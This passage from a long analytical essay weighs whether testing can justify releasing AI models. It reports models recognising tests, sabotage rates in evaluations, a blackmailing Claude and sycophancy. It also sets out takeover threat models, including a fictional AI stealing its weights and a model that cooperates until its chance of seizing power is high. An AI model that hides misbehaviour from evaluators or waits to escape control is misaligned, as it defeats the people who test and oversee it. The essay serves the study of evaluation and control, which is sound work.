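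To estimate *s*, testers need misaligned models to try their tests on. They can deliberately plant flaws in models and count how many they catch, but they must then assume that flaws arising by accident are about as easy to find. The prior also has to come from outside the test. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 addresses these questions in separate claims. One concerns prior expectations, which Anthropic bases on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model. Another covers the findings of its alignment assessment, and a third is that the model is unable to undermine that assessment. Anthropic discusses evaluation awareness under the third claim.

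Laying out the argument this way is sensible because a reader who disagrees can see which number to change. It also shows how much the conclusion depends on beliefs about what training produces. If experience with earlier models consists mainly of clean results on similar tests, it helps less than it seems to, because the sensitivity of those tests was also unknown. Long use by customers is better evidence, provided that somebody would have noticed the harm.

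### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers have responded to evaluation awareness by trying to make their tests more sensitive, for example by making them more realistic. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates the users and computer system that another model interacts with. By default, Petri can produce implausible tools and obviously fake results. They rebuilt the set-up to match Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it to simulate ordinary tasks taken from AISI's records. Most models did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones, and the best model was right 62 per cent of the time.

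Even in the improved set-up, models could still tell that the sabotage scenarios were tests. They often explained that the task was more sensitive and had higher stakes than ordinary work. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, but they also see a reason not to worry too much. A high-stakes task that makes a model suspect a test should also make it suspicious in real use, where it would then behave as it did in the test. This argument holds only while the tasks in tests match those in real use. As companies give models more sensitive work, such tasks may come to seem ordinary, and models could lose the suspicion that kept them careful.

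Telling a model that it is in real use does not stop it from suspecting a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models told this still put the probability of a test at between 15 and 55 per cent. Models can also refuse to help disguise tests, as Opus 4.6 did when Anthropic asked it to write software that would make test prompts look like real ones. It said this would undermine safety evaluations.

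Developers can avoid inventing scenarios by building tests from real usage. Anthropic took 9,000 random requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, ran them again with Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of sabotage below about one in 3,000 for work of that kind. Real requests are convincing, but they seldom give a model much to gain from sabotage, and a tester who adds a temptation makes the task look less real. Anthropic also ran an invented scenario in which the model had to write a filter that would cost the company money each time it flagged something. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the filter, while the older Opus 4.1 did so in 0.8 per cent of cases. Anthropic concedes that this scenario was somewhat leading and contrived.

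Another flaw in recorded conversations is that they keep the style of the model that wrote them. This affects OpenAI's method of replaying the last step of a Codex task with a new model. Li and colleagues found that models of every family judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference persisted even when the model under test rewrote the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations written by models from the same family as the model under test, which is easier for a large developer than for an outside evaluator.

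A third approach leaves the test unchanged but suppresses the model's internal signal that it is being tested. Researchers find the pattern of activity that distinguishes tests from real use, then use a technique called steering to weaken or reverse it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. With Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions from operators and with misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that awareness was not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that later models will recognise tests better and mention it less.

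These experiments are the best evidence so far on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, because researchers alter the model's awareness and keep the task the same. They suggest that ordinary test scores somewhat overstate how well models behave. The size of the effect is harder to judge, since steering can affect more than awareness. Heidari and colleagues found that one model returned empty answers when they steered it too strongly.

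In a companion paper, Santos-Grueiro trains open models so that a simple detector can no longer read the signal at a chosen point in the network. In controlled examples, including a model that wrote insecure code only when it saw a trigger, this training reduced the failures without measurable loss of usefulness. But in some cases the failures stopped while the signal remained readable, and in others they disappeared and then returned as the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes such behaviour harder for a model but is not guaranteed to remove it. If the coding agent still shows no misbehaviour while its developer suppresses one signal of awareness, the developer can lower its estimate that the agent is misaligned and relies on that signal, but it learns much less about whether the agent is misaligned and relies on a different one.

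## Why do some researchers say a theory must come first?

If the coding agent turns out to be misaligned after passing its tests, its developer can usually withdraw it, find out what went wrong and train it again. Some researchers expect developers to build AI systems so capable that this would be impossible. They argue that before building one, developers need a theory that predicts how it will behave. The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president.

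The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. The argument depends on a particular level of capability, at which an AI system, or a group of them, could kill everyone or permanently resist correction if it tried. This can be called the critical level. Yudkowsky and Soares set out most of the reasoning in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. In steps, it runs as follows:

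1. If a system above the critical level is misaligned, nobody will be able to undo the failure.
2. Developers must therefore gather their evidence about alignment from systems below that level.
3. AI systems may behave differently above the level from how they behaved below it.
4. Only with a theory of how these systems work can developers know which of their observations will still hold.

If all four are true, tests alone cannot justify releasing a system above the critical level. That includes internal deployment, because the system would be able to reach the developer's own staff and computers first.

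The argument does not apply to every release. If the coding agent deletes a customer's database, the company can restore it from a backup, so the four premises don't require a theory for that risk. Even a company that accepts all four premises still needs tests to make an inability argument showing that its agent is below the critical level.

To support their book's claim that everyone would die, Yudkowsky and Soares must show that current methods are almost certain to produce a misaligned superintelligence and that it would defeat humanity. The case for needing a theory is more modest, since it requires only a serious chance of both.

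### A failure that nobody can undo

Developers plan to correct a misaligned model by retraining it or shutting it down. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares such plans with NASA's plan for fixing the Viking 1 lander. Engineers could not visit Mars to repair the lander, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after six years on the surface, it was sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. Developers would similarly lose their means of correcting a powerful AI system if its fault was that it resisted retraining and shutdown.

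This could happen even if alignment is a fairly ordinary engineering problem. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* points out that developers might not get a chance to fix "alignment bugs" before they lose control, whereas boilermakers had many chances to fix flaws in their boilers.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) doubts that a misaligned system would succeed. He writes that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI called Sable steals its own parameters, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus thinks people could make each step harder. Companies and laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read everything a stronger model writes. By then there might also be billions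 of other capable AI agents, some of which could help stop a misaligned one.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those other agents on humanity's side, and that any scheme for AI systems to police each other would have to work the first time it mattered. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent the agents from colluding on a large scale.

Kraus's defences would be valuable because they would raise the critical level, letting developers rely on tests for more capable models than before. But the same argument would apply again once a model could defeat the defences. Developers would also have to know roughly where the level is. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, whose author does not claim to speak for the whole institute, argues that nobody does. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help to solve alignment.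 The author replies that AI capable of this may also be capable of causing a catastrophe, and that nobody knows how far apart the two thresholds are, or whether they differ at all.

### What weaker systems can reveal

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine considering a co-worker, Bob, for dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople are watching him and can beat him up or refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI system being tested below the critical level has only small or fake opportunities to seize power.

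A developer could try to convince a weaker model that it has a decisive advantage, then train it not to use that advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model fooled this way differs from the one developers should worry about. A model that has merely read that it controls a weapon may also behave differently from one that has built the weapon and understands it in detail.

Testing the powerful system itself would avoid these problems, but the test could cause the disaster. The MIRI author raises this objection to OpenAI's commitment to learn from iterative deployment as well as from theory. The author's example is the principle that more intelligent minds have a strategic advantage over less intelligent ones. As evidence, the author points out that over the last 50,000 years many large animals died out around the time humans reached their part of the world. People could test the principle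 further by building AI more intelligent than themselves and competing with it, but the author argues that scientific honesty doesn't require running an experiment that will probably kill everyone.

Developers may also fail to notice problems in systems they can safely study. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) observes that most engineers build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if this works for AI, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it does not. A sudden leap in capability or a deceptive model could make this method fail, but Wentworth is more interested in ordinary causes.

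In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the ones they prefer. Wentworth thinks this fixes some problems but also favours any mistakes that people consistently overlook. He compares it to a software executive paying programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Training can favour overlooked mistakes even in a weak model that has no intention of deceiving anyone, as in the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

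People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it in a garage, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans. They never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. An AI adviser could suggest the question, but people still have to judge its advice. Suppose a medieval lord watches an enemy mix a powder from dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser warns him that it will explode, while another says the ritual lets people see distant places. He doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and making the powder himself to find out would be dangerous. Other harms take too long to show up in tests. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have had to last decades to reveal the damage to people.

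Wentworth also borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Trial and error can teach someone how to persuade a voter to back a candidate, because the result is easy to measure, but it cannot teach them how to help the voter work out whether the candidate would be good for society.

Organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, and this has not caused human extinction. Wentworth argues that this is because twentieth-century technology was not powerful enough to make extinction easy. His examples therefore support the need for a theory mainly when the stakes are very high. He also treats the cycle of testing and repair as either working or failing, although developers can often improve it, as OpenAI did with its planted-system test after the Hugging Face break-in.

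### Does gradual progress remove the danger?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* summarises the worry as follows. Developers train AI agents on tasks that people can grade easily, in situations where the agents cannot cause a disaster. The agents may later become far more intelligent and have many more options, and nobody can predict what they will do then. The paper considers this argument much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

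Many critics ask why there should be a sharp line between the two situations. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by their AI company Mechanize, compare AI with the genetic engineering of humans. If people made each generation more intelligent, enhanced humans would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people could notice problems and change course during the many generations in between. Microsoft is already at an intermediate stage, since nobody can simply switch it off, yet it cannot take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a similar period in which they can resist control only in some circumstances. They add that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the debate,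 since their critics say the company's work endangers the world, but their objection is a good one. Kraus also finds that the book does not explain why it expects such a sharp line.

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects similar objections from several reviewers. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI system improving itself to superintelligence almost at once.) The philosopher Will MacAskill, for example, thinks it's misleading to ask whether humans can align a strong superintelligence, because people would begin with a system slightly below human level, use it to help align the next, and so on.

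But even a gradual, predictable process can move too fast for people to respond. *Irretrievability* gives the example of the German invasion of France in 1940. France had built heavy fortifications, the Maginot Line, along most of its border. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because it expected an army to need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week. German troops crossed one battalion after another, but they got through sooner than France expected, and it could not rebuild its defences in that time. The MIRI author finds a similar problem in OpenAI's view that AGI will arrive as one point in a continuous series, since OpenAI also expects AI to begin, within a few years, to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s.

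Behaviour can also change suddenly while capability rises smoothly. Suppose a misaligned system gets a benefit of 1 from cooperating with its developers, *v* from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. If its chance of success is *q*, the expected benefit of attempting a takeover is *q* × *v*, which is greater than 1 only when *q* is greater than 1/*v*. With *v* equal to 2, the system cooperates exactly as an aligned one would until *q* exceeds 50 per cent, then attempts a takeover.

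This example assumes that the system has settled goals, judges its chances correctly and is patient. Real training might produce some systems that want a takeover so much, or estimate *q* so badly, that they would try too early and fail where their developers could see. Kulveit's hope that tripwires will catch early deceivers depends on training producing such systems. Gradual progress therefore helps a great deal if misaligned systems tend to be clumsy before they are dangerous, but much less if they tend to wait until they are likely to succeed.

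Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates these two claims.

*Irretrievability* accepts that earlier experience helps, but uses another spacecraft, the Mars Observer, to show its limits. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics very well, and without that knowledge the mission would have failed much sooner. But a vacuum chamber on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. The essay's position therefore differs from Christiano's mainly on how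 much of the danger earlier experience removes.

### What a theory would add

Experience is most useful to people who can interpret it. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Titan, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted sensors to monitor the carbon-fibre hull and cited them in reply to critics. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency. Titan made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

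OceanGate had measurements, but without a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, it could not tell which readings were dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are worse off. Outside experts had warned OceanGate about its design, and investigators could later establish why the hull failed. In their view, if an AI system killed everyone, people who could somehow go back a week to study it still would not know what it had been thinking.

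Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment research to alchemy to argue that having many plans for aligning superintelligence is no comfort. In the year 1100, alchemists could have offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, and all would have failed because nobody understood the chemistry. The comparison is a useful warning against counting plans, but it goes too far as a description of the field, because developers' methods do change how current models behave, while alchemists never made any gold. Clara Collier, who reviewed their book, argues that the dispute is more about how AI will progress and what it will take to control it than about whether researchers respect the problem.

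In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares describes what a mature science of AI would look like. Researchers would understand trained models well enough to write small programs by hand that do some of what the models do. They would predict strange failures before anyone found them by trial and error. Several teams that had done this would then offer competing accounts of how AI systems change as they grow, and regulators could license more capable systems based on those accounts.

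His first obstacle is that the same understanding would help people build more capable AI, probably before it helped them align it. Research towards a theory could therefore bring the critical level closer. The second obstacle is that without a mature science, regulators cannot tell real solutions from false ones. One company reports that its model rarely says bad words, another that its model cannot yet deceive people, and a third that its AI systems will inform on each other. A regulator who doubts all three claims but cannot say what is missing may find it hard to keep refusing them.

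His third obstacle is that a theory of alignment would have to work on the first attempt that mattered, and most theories do not. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but anyone who used it to steer a spacecraft at close to the speed of light would have failed. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who will make humanity rich if it completes an interstellar delivery and destroy it if it fails. In their example, a regulator would have to forbid the delivery even though scientists had overwhelming evidence for Newton's theory, merely because they could not explain Mercury's orbit.

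A reader of Soares's essay offers the Wright brothers as a counterexample to putting theory first. They began with the published theory of flight, found much of it wrong and collected their own measurements. They solved steering once they had a glider good enough to test solutions on. Waiting for a theory of control before improving the glider might have taken a very long time.

Soares concedes much of this in his third obstacle. He argues that a theory is necessary for safety, but not that it is sufficient, which is why he and Yudkowsky want to halt work on superintelligence rather than just ask for more theorists. He suggests keeping the first high-stakes task as small as possible. Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite in orbit, and a partial theory of alignment might be good enough for a similarly limited task.

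### Can anyone test the argument?

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory cannot be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives AI systems alien motives that only partly match what their developers wanted. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. The supplement to their book lists evidence, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT's sycophancy. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are all human behaviour, so the examples better fit a theory of human-like motives.

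They also think the comparison with evolution fails. Natural selection acts only on genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every parameter directly. Training a network this way is more like upbringing, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call a model's friendliness weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. This is the argument Barnett and colleagues mainly object to. They reply that one could doubt a co-worker's kindness in the same way when he brings homemade biscuits to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

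This is a fair criticism of the book's confidence that a superintelligence would have alien motives. It weakens the argument for needing a theory less, because that argument rests on nobody being able to predict those motives. People trust the colleague because they know a great deal about how human beings behave, including when they could get away with murder. That knowledge amounts to a rough theory with a long record, and nobody has a similar record for AI above the critical level. But Barnett and colleagues are right that the third premise needs a positive reason to expect a change, not just the possibility of one. The best reason Yudkowsky and Soares give is that a system able to take over has an option it never really had before.

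When neither side can calculate the risk, the decision depends largely on who has to prove their case. The MIRI author accuses OpenAI of reversing the burden of proof by treating uncertainty as a reason to go ahead while relying on unproven assumptions of its own. In the reply, the author compares this with a 1954 tobacco advertisement questioning the statistics on lung cancer and a 1997 advertisement in which Mobil said science could not yet settle the causes of global warming. If a company says it is building something far more intelligent than humanity that it does not know how to control and that might cause extinction, the author thinks the company must show that extinction will not happen. Kraus considers the book's thesis unproven but also writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

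Above the critical level, the MIRI author's position is the more reasonable one, because the people at risk have not agreed to the experiment and could not be compensated. That position would be excessive for a coding agent whose worst plausible mistake is losing a database.

### Smaller steps

Some researchers take an intermediate view. They argue that theorists and experimenters are both extrapolating, because everything known about AI, including the observations behind every theory, comes from a world without superintelligence. On this view, neither group can remove the uncertainty completely, and developers should make each extrapolation shorter and more reliable.

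Developers can shorten the extrapolation from tested models to the next one by making each model only slightly more capable than the last and waiting between models. They can make it more reliable by writing down what they expect to happen when a model gains a new ability, and by checking their prediction method against earlier models. Defences such as monitoring by weaker but trusted AI, preparation for pandemics and spare capacity in critical systems would limit the harm when a prediction fails. In a strict version of the view, a developer would not train the next model until it could show that the current one was aligned and explain why.

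Suppose the company wants its coding agent to work overnight without supervision. It would use data from earlier versions to predict how often the new agent will exceed its permissions, then try the agent with a few customers who have good backups. If the agent exceeded its permissions ten times as often as predicted, the company would have to find out why before giving it more freedom.

One of these small steps would still be the first to cross the critical level. But the new system would closely resemble ones that researchers had already studied, and it might be too weak to overcome good defences even if it tried. Small steps are therefore better than one large jump, but they may be hard to keep small. If each model is twice as capable as the last, the absolute gap between models doubles every time. A developer that pauses to understand its model may also fall behind one that does not,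 so the plan probably works only if competition between developers eases.

### Evidence that would shift the debate

Developers could greatly strengthen the case for relying on tests by publishing forecasts of each model's misbehaviour before they test it. If the forecasts were accurate across several generations, that would be good evidence that observations carry over from one generation to the next, especially if some of those models had gained important new abilities. It would also be good evidence if every serious fault appeared in a weak and obvious form before a more capable model showed it.

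The case for theory would grow stronger if a model behaved well until it gained some new opportunity and then did something no earlier model had attempted. It would also grow stronger if researchers found that a model they had trained to stop misbehaving had only learned to hide its misbehavior. The Hugging Face break-in partly fits each side's expectations. OpenAI had not foreseen what its agents would do, but the agents acted openly enough for people to discover it and were far too weak to do irreversible harm.

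Another year of mostly friendly chatbots should do little to settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect weak systems trained to seem friendly to behave that way. They could answer the charge that their view is unfalsifiable by predicting which unfamiliar situations will make a particular model depart from its training, and how. Testers could then put the model in those situations and check the predictions.

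## Could a theory guarantee that a model is safe before release?

Yudkowsky and Soares want a mature theory of alignment before anyone builds an AI system that could defeat humanity. If developers waited for one, the most they could hope for would be a proof that the system is safe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might guarantee that a model is safe before release. It argues that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in AI systems that do safety-critical work, and cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Deeper theory later helped to bring the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

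### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

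Take a controller that switches a pump on and off to fill a tank with gas. The specification is that the pressure must always stay below 10 bar. The world model consists of these assumptions:

- the pressure starts at 9.9 bar or less;
- the pump raises it by at most 0.3 bar in a second, and it never rises while the pump is off;
- the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar.

The controller reads the gauge once a second and runs the pump for the next second only if the reading is 9.4 bar or less.

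To verify this, suppose that the pressure is at most 9.9 bar at the start of some second. If the pump stays off, the pressure doesn't rise. If the pump runs, the gauge showed at most 9.4 bar, so the true pressure was at most 9.6 and can reach at most 9.9. In both cases the next second also starts at 9.9 bar or less, so the same reasoning applies. The pressure therefore never reaches 10 bar, however long the controller runs and whatever readings it gets, which no number of test runs could establish.

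The proof also works if nobody understands the controller. A company could let a neural network decide when to pump and add a simple gate that cuts the power whenever the gauge reads above 9.4 bar. The proof would then depend only on the gate. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise place no conditions on how developers build the AI system itself. Nobody has to understand the proof either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it, even if finding it took enormous effort.

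But the proof covers only the tank in the world model, and the real tank may have a sticking valve. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* in each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a million per second, the guaranteed probability of safety over a day (86,400 seconds) is about 92 per cent. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 95 years of observation without an error in the model to show that *ε* is below one in a billion per second. In practice they need not wait that long, because they can rely on well-tested physics and long records of how pumps and gauges fail, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as that science.

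Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests reach levels 1 to 3, and automated red-teaming reaches level 4, or 5 if it also uses the model's internal states. They call a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least level 8, where the developer can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

### What is missing for the coding agent

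Some of the coding agent's jobs resemble the tank example. One of the paper's examples is translating a program from the programming language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to have none of the security flaws on a list. The world model covers the inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. If the agent had to supply a proof with every translation, customers could check the proof and would not need to care about the agent's motives. By 2024, researchers had produced such proofs only for some simple kinds of translation.

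The company, however, wants to sell an agent that works on live databases, reads messages and installs other people's software. A reader of Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) explains why proving such an agent safe is much harder. Programmers can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, because that depends only on the program. To prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet, they would have to describe every system the program might touch and every way each could break. The agent's customers would be even harder to describe, because people can't be copied and studied in full detail as software can.

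Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Nor can the developer safely substitute something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, because a capable system might reduce complaints without preventing harm, much as Wentworth's programmers reduced error messages without fixing the software. (This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

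One of the paper's replies is to write a specification that is stricter than necessary but easier to state. For example, the company could forbid the agent to delete anything and instead let it move files to an archive that only the customer can empty. This works well for deletion, though some customers will want an agent that can delete things. A similar rule against misleading a user would be much harder to write.

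Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This reply is only partly fair, because a developer that trains a model on people's ratings also relies on an imperfect target but does not claim a guarantee.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson objects mainly to the world model. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world. He finds it puzzling that leading researchers dismiss limits that working engineers have known about for decades.

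Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the comments that physicists do have a complete account of the laws behind everyday events. He added that each branch of engineering has its own formal models, and that some scientists are translating theirs into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Another reader objected that engineers use different approximations for each problem and fill the gaps with experiments. The reader argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under high pressure.

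The second reader's point matters more for release decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect understanding of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the details of human cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proposals of this kind in biology would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

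The framework does allow for ignorance. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. It can also list everything a person might do without predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues add that anyone who relies on an AI system makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a strong reason to write world models, even poor ones. But a sufficiently cautious list of what people might do will include a customer who takes harmless advice and does something terrible with it, so no useful agent could be shown to be safe in every case.

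They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a system needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier must cover every plan. The system's knowledge might also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

People are especially hard to model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a proponent, recommends the approach for AI systems that are no longer safe to talk to directly because they might exploit human psychology. A critic asked how anyone would model human psychology soundly, or specify that a system must not exploit it. Another commenter agreed that much of the proposal was at an early stage, but thought the post was right that AI could help secure software.

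### Does undecidability rule out a guarantee?

Some critics think that mathematics already rules out such a guarantee. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given program would ever delete a file. For any program *P* that deletes nothing, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker could tell whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs (the halting problem), so the checker cannot exist.

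Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the theorem to argue that universal verification of general-purpose AI is impossible.

This is correct about universal verification, but a developer only needs a proof for the one system it wants to release, not a checker that is right about every possible program. The tank controller shows that such proofs can exist. A checker can also be inconclusive about some systems, as long as the developer doesn't release them. Omohundro similarly writes that engineers can design systems so that people can verify them.

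A language model that reads a limited amount of text and predicts the next word performs a fixed number of operations, so in principle someone could check it on every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and inputs of 1,000 fragments, there are about 10 to the power 4,699 inputs, which is far too many to check. The coding agent is different because it writes and runs its own programs, and Rice's theorem applies to those. Its developer could require a proof for each program before the agent may run it, but would have to give up some useful programs.

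More recent results need similar care. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. Roughly, no known method solves these problems quickly in every case, though many cases may be easy. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under strict definitions. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume is safe, and a generally intelligent system always matches or exceeds human ability. A company can avoid this conflict by selling an agent that sometimes fails at a task a person could do, as every existing agent does.

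### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each output against a specification.

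In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme for developing AI systems for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought models would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the teams applying for the money. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

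In May 2026, ARIA published a new plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*. Its author, Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA has also cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, partly because it was wrong to expect that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

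By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects, with a total of £22 million, to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

These projects could make releases safer. If the coding agent's sandbox were proven secure, the company could rely on control for more capable versions of the agent. But the proof wouldn't predict what the agent will do with the access its customers give it. ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly and agreement looked unlikely, so its decision is evidence about how much time there is for this work rather than evidence that a guarantee is impossible.

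### Estimating rare behaviour from a model's structure

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, has a more modest aim than proof. It wants to estimate how often a model will do something by analysing how the model works, instead of running it many times and counting.

Suppose a program sounds an alarm only when 30 switches are all on, and each switch is on half the time. A million test runs would almost certainly produce no alarm. Someone who read the program and assumed the switches were independent could multiply one half by itself 30 times and estimate about one alarm in a billion runs. If the reader noticed that two of the switches always move together, the estimate would double. It would not be a proof, because the reader might have missed other connections, but it would be far more informative than the million clean runs.

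Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for doing this on real but very small language models with one, two or four layers. They used eight kinds of input, including English, Spanish and computer code, and estimated how often a model would pick a particular unlikely word fragment as the next one. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on more than four billion inputs of each kind. They then selected fragments that the model picked between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect the model to pick the fragment even once.

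The researchers compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. In importance sampling, they search for inputs that make the output more likely, then correct the estimate for having favoured those inputs. In activation extrapolation, they record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to it, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the rare output. The second approach is closer to the center's aim because it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the behaviour.

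Activation extrapolation and importance sampling both did better than simple sampling, and importance sampling did best. In one set of results, giving every fragment the same estimate produced an average error of 6.5 across the eight kinds of input. The average errors were 5.8 and 3.8 for the two versions of activation extrapolation, and 3.3 and 2.2 for the two versions of importance sampling. The ranking varied with the kind of input, and in a few cases the better extrapolation method beat one or both versions of importance sampling.

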